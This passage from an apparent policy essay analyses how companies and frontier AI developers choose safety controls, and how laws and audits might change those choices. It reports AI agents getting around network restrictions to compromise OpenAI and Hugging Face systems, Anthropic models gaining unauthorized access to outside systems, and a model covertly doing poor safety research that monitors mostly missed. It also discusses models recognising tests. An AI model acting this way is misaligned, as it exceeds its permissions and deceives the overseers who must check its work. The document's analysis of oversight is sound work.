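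The better-equipped organizations were also more willing to take risks. Fifty-four percent would let agents handle financial transactions without a person's prior approval, compared with 33% of the others. Organizations may therefore use some of the protection from new controls to give agents more power rather than to reduce losses. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) led with the savings these organizations reported, which could help EY sell its services but don't measure safety.

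### How infrastructure companies detect unapproved AI

Interviews can show more about how an organization came to adopt a control. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 leaders and managers at 27 Australian organizations that run communications, energy or water services, between December 2025 and April 2026. The researchers, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, asked about shadow AI, the use of AI tools that the organization has not approved. Only one organization had seen none, and it credited blocking such tools early.

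The organizations detected shadow AI mainly with monitoring and data-loss prevention software, which watches for sensitive information leaving the company. Participants named products such as Microsoft Purview, CrowdStrike and Netskope. One organization counted more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Companies also use this software against older risks, such as employees emailing out confidential files, so these interviews are some of the clearest evidence that existing tools shape AI controls.

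The choice was also sensible, because most reported incidents involved employees uploading company documents to public chatbots. But software that looks for uploads will mostly find that kind of incident. Participants knew it could miss an employee who photographed a screen or used a personal phone. Some also described suppliers switching on AI features in software the organization had already approved, which let employees use approved tools and data in ways nobody had assessed. A company's existing tools can thus influence which hazards it notices, and its incident record may then seem to confirm that it chose the right tools.

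The study's participants reported no unapproved AI agents, only people chatting with public tools. That may be true, but they may also have missed some. About a quarter of the large US companies in EY's September survey admitted they couldn't detect such agents.

Besides using existing security tools, many organizations gave employees an approved assistant, usually Microsoft Copilot, so they would have less reason to use others. Some blocked public tools only after doing this. Providing an assistant addressed the cause of the problem, since employees mostly turned to shadow AI to work faster. Nearly all organizations also relied on training and similar measures. The training stressed handling sensitive data but rarely mentioned shadow AI, so it was close to what companies already taught.

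Every organization blocked the AI system DeepSeek following government advice, but their approaches differed on everything else. An explicit instruction from outside produced more uniform behavior than years of shared professional practice, at least for a control that takes only a few minutes to apply.

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues acknowledge that they spoke mainly to senior people, who may not see what employees do every day, and that they relied solely on participants' own accounts of what happened.

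### Evidence that companies do build new controls

Deng and colleagues' review suggests that studying companies at a single point in time can understate how much they change. In early studies, many practitioners had never tested an AI system for fairness, and those who had often did so on their own initiative or after a public embarrassment. In studies published after 2023, many described established testing procedures inside their companies. Documentation of AI systems developed similarly, and some practitioners now have it among their performance targets. Both fairness testing and documentation were new to most of the people who adopted them.

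The review also found decoupling. In finance, hiring and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, organizations often formally required fairness testing but rarely gave anyone the support or expertise to do it well. Some practitioners also feared that documentation would turn into a compliance exercise.

Most of this evidence comes from comparing different people at different times. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. About 80% included participants from the United States, and only nine included any from Asia. For one study, a researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and found that they had come to see AI ethics as more important. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence of change than comparing two unrelated samples, but this study concerns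 attitudes more than controls.

### Why one survey can't show what came first

The wording of a survey question can greatly change the result. In June 2025, EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025) reported that only a third of companies had responsible controls for their current AI models. A few months later, 975 executives told EY that their organizations had, on average, seven of nine responsible-AI measures in place, and fewer than 2% had no plans for a given measure, which EY (2025) treated as strong progress. Companies can't have changed that much over one summer. Only 12% of executives in the later survey could match the right controls to five AI risks, so many who reported having the measures may not have known what they were for.

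The EY poll of technology executives found that 85% put speed to market ahead of "exhaustive" vetting, a word that makes the alternative sound unreasonable. In a survey of 3,600 managers at large companies by the research firm Vanson Bourne, 45% put strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, and only 26% chose deploying AI as fast as possible (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

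Even perfectly accurate survey answers would not show the order in which companies adopted their controls. Suppose a policy takes one month to write, and a barrier against hidden instructions takes a year to build and test. The table shows three invented industries, each surveyed after six months.

| What every company in the industry did | Have a policy at 6 months | Have a barrier at 6 months | Have a barrier at 12 months |
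|---|---|---|---|
| Started both on the first day | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Wrote a policy and never tried to build a barrier | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Tried to build a barrier, gave up after four months, then wrote a policy | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The six-month survey gives the same result for all three industries, although only the companies in the second settled for the familiar control without trying anything else. A second survey at 12 months would identify the first industry but not separate the other two. To separate them, the researcher would need the dates each company started and stopped work.

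The dates when a company adopted its controls would not establish why it adopted them in that order. A company may write its policy first because engineers need to know what an agent is allowed to do before they can build a barrier that enforces those limits.

A better study would follow the same companies for several years. The researchers would first publish a list of controls, marking which counted as familiar and which as needed, so that they could not reclassify any later. They would then use software settings, purchase records and change logs to date when each control was adopted, instead of relying on memory. Deng and colleagues also call for more research that follows practitioners over time.

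To separate the explanations, researchers could look for events that should affect adoption under only one of them. If companies adopt controls because their existing tools provide them, adoption should jump among a software supplier's customers when the supplier turns on a defense against prompt injection by default. Suppose the share with the defense rises from 15% to 70% among those customers and from 15% to 25% at similar companies that use other software. The default then accounts for about 45 percentage points of the increase, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed alike. If companies adopt controls because auditors check them, there should be a similar jump among companies that want a certificate when it adds a test of AI agents. If a security chief changes employers and the same controls soon appear at the new company, that would point to familiarity.

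An experiment could offer free red teaming to randomly chosen companies and test whether they then build more of the needed controls than companies that weren't offered it. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 20% to 30%, it would need about 290 companies in each group, more than five times as many in total as IANS surveyed. The researchers should also send every company's agent the same hidden instructions and count how many it obeys, because a company can report having a defense that doesn't work.

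## The safety frameworks of frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers publish far more about their safety controls than most of the companies in those surveys. By May 2025, 12 companies had released a safety framework, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). A framework describes what a developer intends to do, so it is better evidence of which controls the developer chose than of how well they work.

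### From a capability threshold to a safeguard

The developer first describes how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by coaching someone through producing a virus. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which this becomes a serious risk. Staff test new models for that ability. If they find it, or can no longer rule it out, the developer is supposed to apply the safeguards specified for that threshold.

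One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its first ones, limits on which customers can be exempt from the filters, rewards for outsiders who find ways past them, and security against theft.

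A threshold like this adds something that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. But "significantly" is not a number, so two honest developers could test the same model and disagree about whether it crosses the threshold. Tests also become less informative as models improve. A model that fails an easy test is clearly below the threshold, but one that passes every test may be above it, or the tests may just be too easy. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated research was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

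OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each type of danger it tracks. OpenAI published this version in April 2025 and was rewriting it by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It tightened their definitions in September 2025 and added another type, tracked capability levels, in some areas in April 2026.

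| Hazard | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Precedent for the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | No separate threshold; security rises with the other thresholds | Security controls once a model is rated High | A recommended security level for each capability level | Ordinary computer security |
| Chemical or biological weapons | Model significantly helps people with basic training; filters and access limits | Model helps novices make known weapons; safeguards against misuse | Model helps attackers with limited resources; safeguards against misuse | Content moderation, in part |
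| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High and Critical levels | Model helps with high-impact attacks | Content moderation, in part |
| Models acting against their developers' intentions | Sabotage with catastrophic results is plausible; a "strong argument" that it won't happen | No tracked category; a High cyber rating triggers some safeguards | Model could undermine human control; approach still exploratory | Controls on employees, in part |

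### Theft of model weights

A stolen model can run without its filters, so the other safeguards depend partly on preventing theft. The controls against theft are mostly ones that a bank's head of security would recognize. In October 2024, Anthropic listed 17 groups of security measures that it planned for more dangerous models, including permissions limited to each employee's role, quick security fixes, central storage of logs, penetration tests and a risk council that would follow ISO 27001. Anthropic adapted some of the measures to protect model weights, for example by requiring a colleague's approval before anyone got temporary access to them.

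Anthropic's current policy is less specific. For its higher thresholds, it recommends security roughly equal to the fourth of five levels defined by the research organization RAND. That level should stop most ordinary operations by the world's most capable state hackers. But this is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Google DeepMind also uses RAND's levels.

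In May 2025 Anthropic also changed its security standard for models that could help a novice build a weapon, dropping the requirement to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. If so, Anthropic was right to put its effort elsewhere. However, it made the change eight days before it first applied the standard to a model, so it may also have lowered the standard to make sure it could meet it.

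In a 2025 study, AI companies scored much lower on securing model weights than on their promises to the US government overall, almost the opposite of what we would expect if they favored the controls they know. Researchers from universities including Brown, Harvard and Stanford used detailed rubrics to score 16 companies' public disclosures against eight promises from the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which included testing models for dangers such as biological and cyber misuse. The average overall score was 54%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. For securing model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

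The 17% average is evidence against a simple version of the claim that organizations start with familiar controls, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers could score only public information, and a company may protect its weights well without disclosing how, partly to avoid helping thieves. The 16 companies also included some, such as Adobe and Salesforce, that don't train frontier models. The five companies that scored above zero must have averaged about 54% (17% × 16 ÷ 5), the same as the average across all eight promises. The result is stronger evidence against the idea that companies choose controls because they are easy to audit, since a company that wanted outsiders to check its security would have disclosed more.

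Homewood and colleagues report that Anthropic holds an ISO 27001 certificate and that OpenAI has committed to outside audits of its security controls. Auditors could fairly easily adapt these familiar checks to cover the security of model weights, but no profession has decades of experience checking whether a model intends to deceive its developer.

### Misuse for weapons and cyberattacks

The main safeguard against misuse is a set of AI filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Email providers and social networks have filtered content for years, but they can tolerate some misses. A developer trying to keep weapons instructions from a determined user can tolerate far fewer, so it has to test the filters by attacking them.

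Anthropic set itself a measurable goal for these attacks. It already ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding ways past the filters. In February 2026 it promised to have, by January 2027, an internal method at least as good at finding ways past them as all the bounty's participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this work in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological-weapons filters between April 20 and September 11. Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself. Even so, the goal concerned whether a control resists attack, which is much closer to the harm than the completion rates companies record for phishing training.

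Even a strong filter gives no protection when it is switched off. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). Most of the contractors were presumably doing ordinary work, and the figure doesn't measure attempted misuse. The gap resembles the one in the payment-card standard, whose safeguards covered only part of a company's network. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in a risk report and downgraded the verdict it had reached in February.

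The frameworks differ more on cyberattacks. Anthropic's has no threshold for them. The company says it wants its policy to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and that other policies cover other harms. Familiarity doesn't explain this decision, since hacking is the AI danger that security teams understand best.

OpenAI has a cyber threshold, and *Path to Astra*, which the company published on September 1, 2026, rates its Astra model Critical, the higher level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 edition, had noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical models. OpenAI defined the Critical level more than 16 months before a model reached it,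 but was still rewriting the framework two weeks before it announced the rating.

In August, before OpenAI announced the rating, Constantin reported that the company's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. That is a large expense for a company whose business depends on computing power. A developer that adopted only the controls its existing tools made cheap would not have accepted this expense.

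### Models that act against their developers' intentions

Researchers call a model misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's threshold covers models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The most immediate case is a model used inside an AI company, where it might influence how its successor is trained or the evidence the company uses to judge safety.

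Once a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic thinks a developer should make a "strong argument" that such sabotage won't happen. The argument would probably combine limits on the model's access, code review, monitoring, and evidence that the model lacks the ability or inclination to do it. Companies already use access limits and code review to guard against careless or dishonest employees, but evidence about a model's inclinations has no close precedent. Anthropic itself has committed to describing its models and precautions in a Risk Report every three to six months.

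Earlier editions of Anthropic's policy listed the controls required at each level of danger. Anthropic now finds such lists "overly rigid" for future models and prefers to specify what the developer must argue. The change may produce better safety work, because a list written in 2024 could easily name the wrong controls for a model built in 2027. It also makes the policy harder to audit, since an outsider can check a list item by item but needs expertise to judge an argument.

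Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 makes such an argument from eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere, but that Anthropic doesn't know about, is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim, including experience with earlier models and a direct assessment of the current ones. On their own, two of these make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely", and the other two make it "unlikely".

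Several weak lines of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. As an invented example, suppose the odds of hidden misalignment are even before anyone looks, and each of four lines of evidence divides them by three. The odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. But if all four lines have the same flaw, together they may provide little more evidence than one, and the odds would fall only to 1 to 3, or 25%. A model that recognized when people were testing it could create such a flaw. Anthropic lists the possibility that its models recognize tests more than it believes among the argument's limitations.

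OpenAI's approach to misalignment in 2025 was less direct. Its framework had no tracked category for misalignment, and according to the commentary on the framework, only the cyber category triggered safeguards against it. The link makes sense because a model that can break into computers could do more damage if it turned against its developer, but a model could also mislead the people who rely on its research without hacking anything. Google DeepMind set levels for a model's ability to undermine human control, but described its approach as exploratory and said it was still actively researching safeguards for the most capable models.

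A small version of the hazard has already occurred. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without a person directing the individual steps. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers noticed some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

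At Target, too, staff received a warning before they understood it. Network restrictions and the investigation of unusual traffic are among the oldest controls in computer security, and OpenAI needed both to work. Some of the controls needed against misaligned models are therefore familiar, and developers have to apply them more thoroughly. Others are not yet dependable. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its monitors had mostly failed to detect when a model covertly did poor work on safety research.

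### The developers' reply

Developers can reply that they have put their most specific safeguards where the danger is most urgent and the methods are ready. Anthropic already applies its weapons safeguards, and OpenAI has a model that can break into well-protected systems. If a model were stolen, its safeguards against either danger could immediately become useless. For misaligned models, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests or safeguards will be needed. A developer that commits to a particular technique now might choose one that doesn't work.

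The history of the misuse filters supports this reply. In October 2024 they were still a plan. Anthropic has since built them, found gaps in them and developed a better way to attack them. A company that only extended its old security program would have stopped at the 17 groups of security measures.

But immature methods don't explain why a developer should keep building more capable models before the methods are ready. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Pausing is expensive, but it doesn't require new science.

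Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy in February. It now argues that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. It still promises to delay in some cases, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, or strong evidence that all relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk. Both conditions depend on Anthropic's judgment of its rivals, who reveal little about their unreleased models.

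In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, says he thinks stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies must slow down enough to do it safely. He disagrees with those who would stop partly about competitors and partly about whether a company can control a misaligned model with the methods it will have in time. Frameworks can't settle either question because they describe what one company will do.

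### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns a danger that is hard to measure. A developer whose AI does much of its research may improve its models faster than people can check them. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it sees or expects the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly in large part because of automation. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if models normally improved ninefold in a year on some measure of computing and efficiency, they would instead improve 81-fold (9 × 9).

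In August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read an unredacted version of the evidence. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. The evidence was too uncertain to reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

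On November 10, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that forecasts let a company act before the acceleration appears in its results, but that Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check them. The company was still "evaluating the implications" of its decision.

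By the end of the month, Anthropic had announced one new control. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The wait addresses the stated danger by giving people time to check a model before it helps build another. It is also easy to audit by comparing two dates, but those dates won't show whether staff used the two weeks for tests that could have found a problem.

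### How outsiders grade and check the frameworks

Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 frameworks in late 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best features of all 12 would have scored only 52%. Many of the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk, which regulators in industries such as nuclear power have long used. Low scores on such criteria suggest that developers have borrowed much less from those industries than from computer security, which their staff already knew.

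The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' wider safety practices. In its December 2025 index, based on 35 indicators, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company did better than a D for "existential safety", which includes plans for controlling much more capable AI. This area received the lowest marks, and it covers the hazard on which the frameworks are least specific. The grades depend on the panel's judgment, and the institute's choice of indicators reflects its concerns.

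In its November 2026 review, METR could examine private data and say whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasoning, rather than give a score. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether the missing material mattered. This made the review more informative about one question than a grade based on public documents, though it covered only one company and one hazard.

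Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a developer followed its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its implementation are good enough. Compliance reviews may catch lapses the company has missed, and Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. But a developer could pass every compliance review with a framework that would not prevent a disaster.

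Anthropic plans to have an outside party review its compliance about once a year and says the review will examine procedures, "not substantive outcomes". It has separate rules for outside experts who judge the content of its Risk Reports. These experts may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their revenue should not depend entirely on it and similar companies. These rules are stricter than the usual arrangement for SOC 2 reports. However, the policy requires an expert review only when a Risk Report covers a model beyond the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that readers need, or when the trust that helps oversee the company requests one.

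Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months. The company found that this schedule made teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods, so it extended the interval to six months. The multitask model predicts this problem when a deadline is easier to check than the quality of the work. In its 2024 compliance review, Anthropic reported that one round had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. An auditor could find the delay from a calendar, but only a specialist would notice the weak tests, which are more likely than the delay to hide a danger.

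### What California and the European Union require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, protects unreleased weights and uses outside assessors. It must also address the risk that a model used inside the company escapes oversight. Developers must publish information about each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers.

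The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and names four risks that developers must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A developer must decide beforehand how much risk it will accept, state which attackers its security should withstand, and report to the EU's AI Office on each model it releases. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or it cannot find anyone qualified.

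Both sets of rules take much of their structure from what companies were already doing. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, other developers followed, and GovAI notes that these documents became a foundation for SB 53, the European rules and New York's RAISE Act. In DiMaggio and Powell's terms, developers imitated one another before governments applied coercive pressure. In May, OpenAI (2026) explained how it meets the California and European rules. It kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation and said that its internal practices go beyond what the law requires.

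California can now fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its promises, although that is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer large enough to be covered. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue for violating the AI Act. The European code also requires developers to assess the risks of loss of control and manipulation, even if their own frameworks gave these little attention. Neither set of rules sets the capability level at which a developer must withhold a model or requires approval before release, as one bill in Congress would.

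A law that punishes developers for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises a specific test every month and another promises to test "as appropriate". If both miss a month, only the first has clearly broken its promise. Anthropic replaced its lists of required controls the month after SB 53 took effect. The timing is weak evidence that the law caused the change, because Anthropic's stated reasons were competition and the rigidity of such lists, and it had been making its requirements less prescriptive since 2024. Anthropic also says it will use separate documents to meet legal requirements that differ from its policy, so regulators will need to compare those documents with the policy its staff use to make decisions.

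## Which rules would change the choice of controls at frontier developers

California and the European Union hold developers to plans that the developers write themselves. The White House has also asked each company to hire an outside auditor, but there is no penalty for a company that doesn't. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

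### What the accord asks auditors to do

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord describes four layers of controls. In the first, the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, during training and in use, and keeps the models from breaking into other systems. In the second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults. In the third, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work. In the fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

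The auditor therefore examines controls the company chose, and reports to the company's own board. The report does not go to the government, customers or the public under any of the four layers. A board committee is a better audience than the managers whose work the auditor criticizes, but directors answer to shareholders, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor also asks for rules, arguing that they would protect careful auditors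 from competitors who undercut them with poor work.

In early December, the companies set deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting. The auditor has no deadline for finishing.

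The deadline for hiring an auditor therefore comes a month before the deadline for the standards. An audit starts from written criteria, and these auditors may not have any at first. We would expect this order if companies favored steps that are easy to verify, because anyone can confirm that a company has hired an auditor. The order may also just reflect how long each step takes. An experienced auditor could help write better standards, although Desai warns that a firm that helped design the controls may not judge them objectively.

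In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord's value depends partly on whether developers reduce the danger or only meet the visible commitments.

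### A model of proxy compliance

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, built a mathematical model of that choice. It has two players, a vendor that supplies an AI system and a deployer that uses it in its business. A regulator follows fixed rules. The events happen in this order:

1. The vendor chooses how easy the system is to audit (*t*) and how much to do to prevent harm (*e*, for mitigation).
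2. The deployer sees both choices and decides whether to adopt the system. It does so only if *t* reaches a minimum, such as a certificate that its purchasing department demands. It then chooses how closely to monitor the system (*m*).
3. Harm either occurs or does not. If it occurs and there is usable evidence, the regulator penalizes the vendor.

The probability of harm is θ − *e*, where θ is the risk without any mitigation, and it can't fall below zero. The probability that usable evidence exists is

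p = 1 − exp(−α*t* − β*m*)

In this formula, α and β measure how much auditability and monitoring help to produce evidence, and each extra unit of either helps less than the last. If α is 1, *t* is 0.2 and nobody monitors, the probability of evidence is about 18%.

The vendor's expected penalty is the size of the penalty times the probability of harm times (p + Δ), where Δ stands for independent audits that don't depend on the vendor's cooperation.

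The vendor raises *t* only to the visible minimum, because the deployer adopts the system at that point and the vendor gains nothing from making it easier to audit. Further auditability would cost money and raise the total probability of evidence against the vendor, even though the deployer would monitor a little less in response.

The vendor also prevents less harm than would be best for society. It adds mitigation until the next unit costs more than it saves in expected penalties, and if evidence is unlikely, those penalties are smaller than society's expected loss. Burnat and Davidson call this outcome "proxy compliance".

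Switching costs make the problem worse. A deployer that finds a fault can use the evidence to get compensation or to threaten to leave, but the threat is weak if the deployer has built its operations around the system. The deployer then has less reason to monitor, so it collects less evidence, and the vendor does less to prevent harm.

### How much an independent audit changes in the example

Burnat and Davidson work through an example with an initial risk of 0.6 and a minimum auditability of 0.2. They set the remaining cost and sensitivity parameters to 1.

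| Switching costs | Independent audit | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (9) | None (0) | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Low (1) | None (0) | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Low (1) | Strong (1) | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The vendor meets the visible requirement in every row. Lower switching costs reduce expected harm by about 27%, and adding a strong independent audit eliminates it. An audit strength of about 0.42 would be enough to eliminate expected harm at any level of switching costs. With high switching costs and an audit strength of 0.2, the same equations give an expected harm of about 0.19.

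Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers as illustrations and didn't fit them to data, so the numbers aren't evidence that a real audit would work better than lower switching costs. They do show how the parts of the argument connect, which makes it easier to see where frontier AI differs.

One difference is that customers have little reason to monitor for catastrophes. If a model helped someone release a virus, most of the victims would have no connection to the companies that had bought access to it. When a developer uses a new model only for its own research, there is no customer to monitor it. Without any monitoring or independent audit, expected harm in the example is 0.42. Making it easier to switch suppliers would do little to reduce such hazards, so reducing them would depend more on independent checks.

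### Two assumptions that fail for catastrophes

The example also assumes that the penalty is as large as society's whole loss. No company could pay that after a catastrophe. If the vendor could pay only a twentieth of the loss, expected harm in the last row of the table would be about 0.53 instead of zero, even with the same strong audit. The audit fails here because the regulator acts only after the harm, so the audit only makes a small penalty more likely. To prevent a catastrophe, an auditor's findings need consequences beforehand, such as a delayed release.

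The other assumption is that auditors test for the right harm. The model has one kind of harm and one kind of mitigation, and a stronger audit always produces more evidence about that harm. If half of the 0.6 risk came from a hazard the auditors never tested, the audit would give the vendor no new reason to reduce that half. If work on the two hazards also competed for the same engineers' time, as tasks do in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the audit could make the untested hazard worse.

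Burnat and Davidson recognize part of this problem. They write that outside audits can become proxy compliance, because auditors and the companies they audit may both benefit from looking rigorous. In the model, an audit done for show would add little to Δ.

### Six kinds of rule and three bills

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, and none is law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in what else they would do:

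- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

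The bills combine several of the tools that governments can use to influence a developer's choice of controls.

| Kind of rule | What it rewards | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed controls | Carrying out the listed measures | The list may omit a hazard or go out of date | The payment-card standard |
| Company-written plans | Keeping one's own promises | Vague promises are harder to break | California's SB 53 |
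| Outcome tests | Getting better results | Disasters are too rare to measure | Evaluations under the three bills |
| Independent access | Fixing faults that an outsider could find | The outsider may have no power to act | Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act |
| Incident reports | Preventing small failures, or failing to notice them | The company has to recognize an incident | The White House's planned reporting system |
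| Liability | Preventing harms that victims can prove | The developer can't pay for the largest ones | The SAFE AI Act |

### Prescribed controls and company-written plans

Prescribing a control works well when the hazard is familiar and experts agree on the remedy. The Australian infrastructure organizations responded to shadow AI in different ways, but all of them blocked DeepSeek after the government advised it. A law could require developers to restrict access to model weights and cut test agents off from the internet. Both controls are well understood, and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that developers need to apply them more thoroughly.

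Rules that prescribe specific controls can't do much when nobody knows which controls work. For example, a regulator could not name a monitor that reliably detects models secretly doing poor safety research. It could require developers to have some kind of monitor, but they would then have a reason to buy the cheapest one that met the requirement.

Company-written plans allow for this ignorance, because the developer can change its controls as it learns. But the developer then sets the visible minimum standard it must meet. The accord has the same weakness, because the companies themselves set the minimum standards due in January. A government can raise the minimum by naming hazards that every plan must address, as the European code does, or by giving a regulator the power to reject an inadequate plan. That regulator would need staff who can tell whether the developer's argument is sound.

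### Independent access and incident reports

Access determines how much an auditor can discover. Burnat and Davidson cite research which found that a rigorous audit of a frontier model requires access to its weights, training data and earlier test records, as well as the ability to question it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same first step, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

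This goes well beyond reviewing documents, but a developer that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it. Rosenbacke and colleagues also point out that outside evaluators can look and warn but can't stop anything. METR could warn that Anthropic's models might have crossed the automated-research threshold, but only Anthropic could decide what to do. A legal right of access would be stronger if the regulator chose the evaluators, paid them from a fee on all developers, and had to respond publicly to their warnings.

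Giving evaluators access to models also creates some risk. Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real organizations from a testing environment that another company ran. An evaluator that works with dangerous models therefore needs the same security as the developer.

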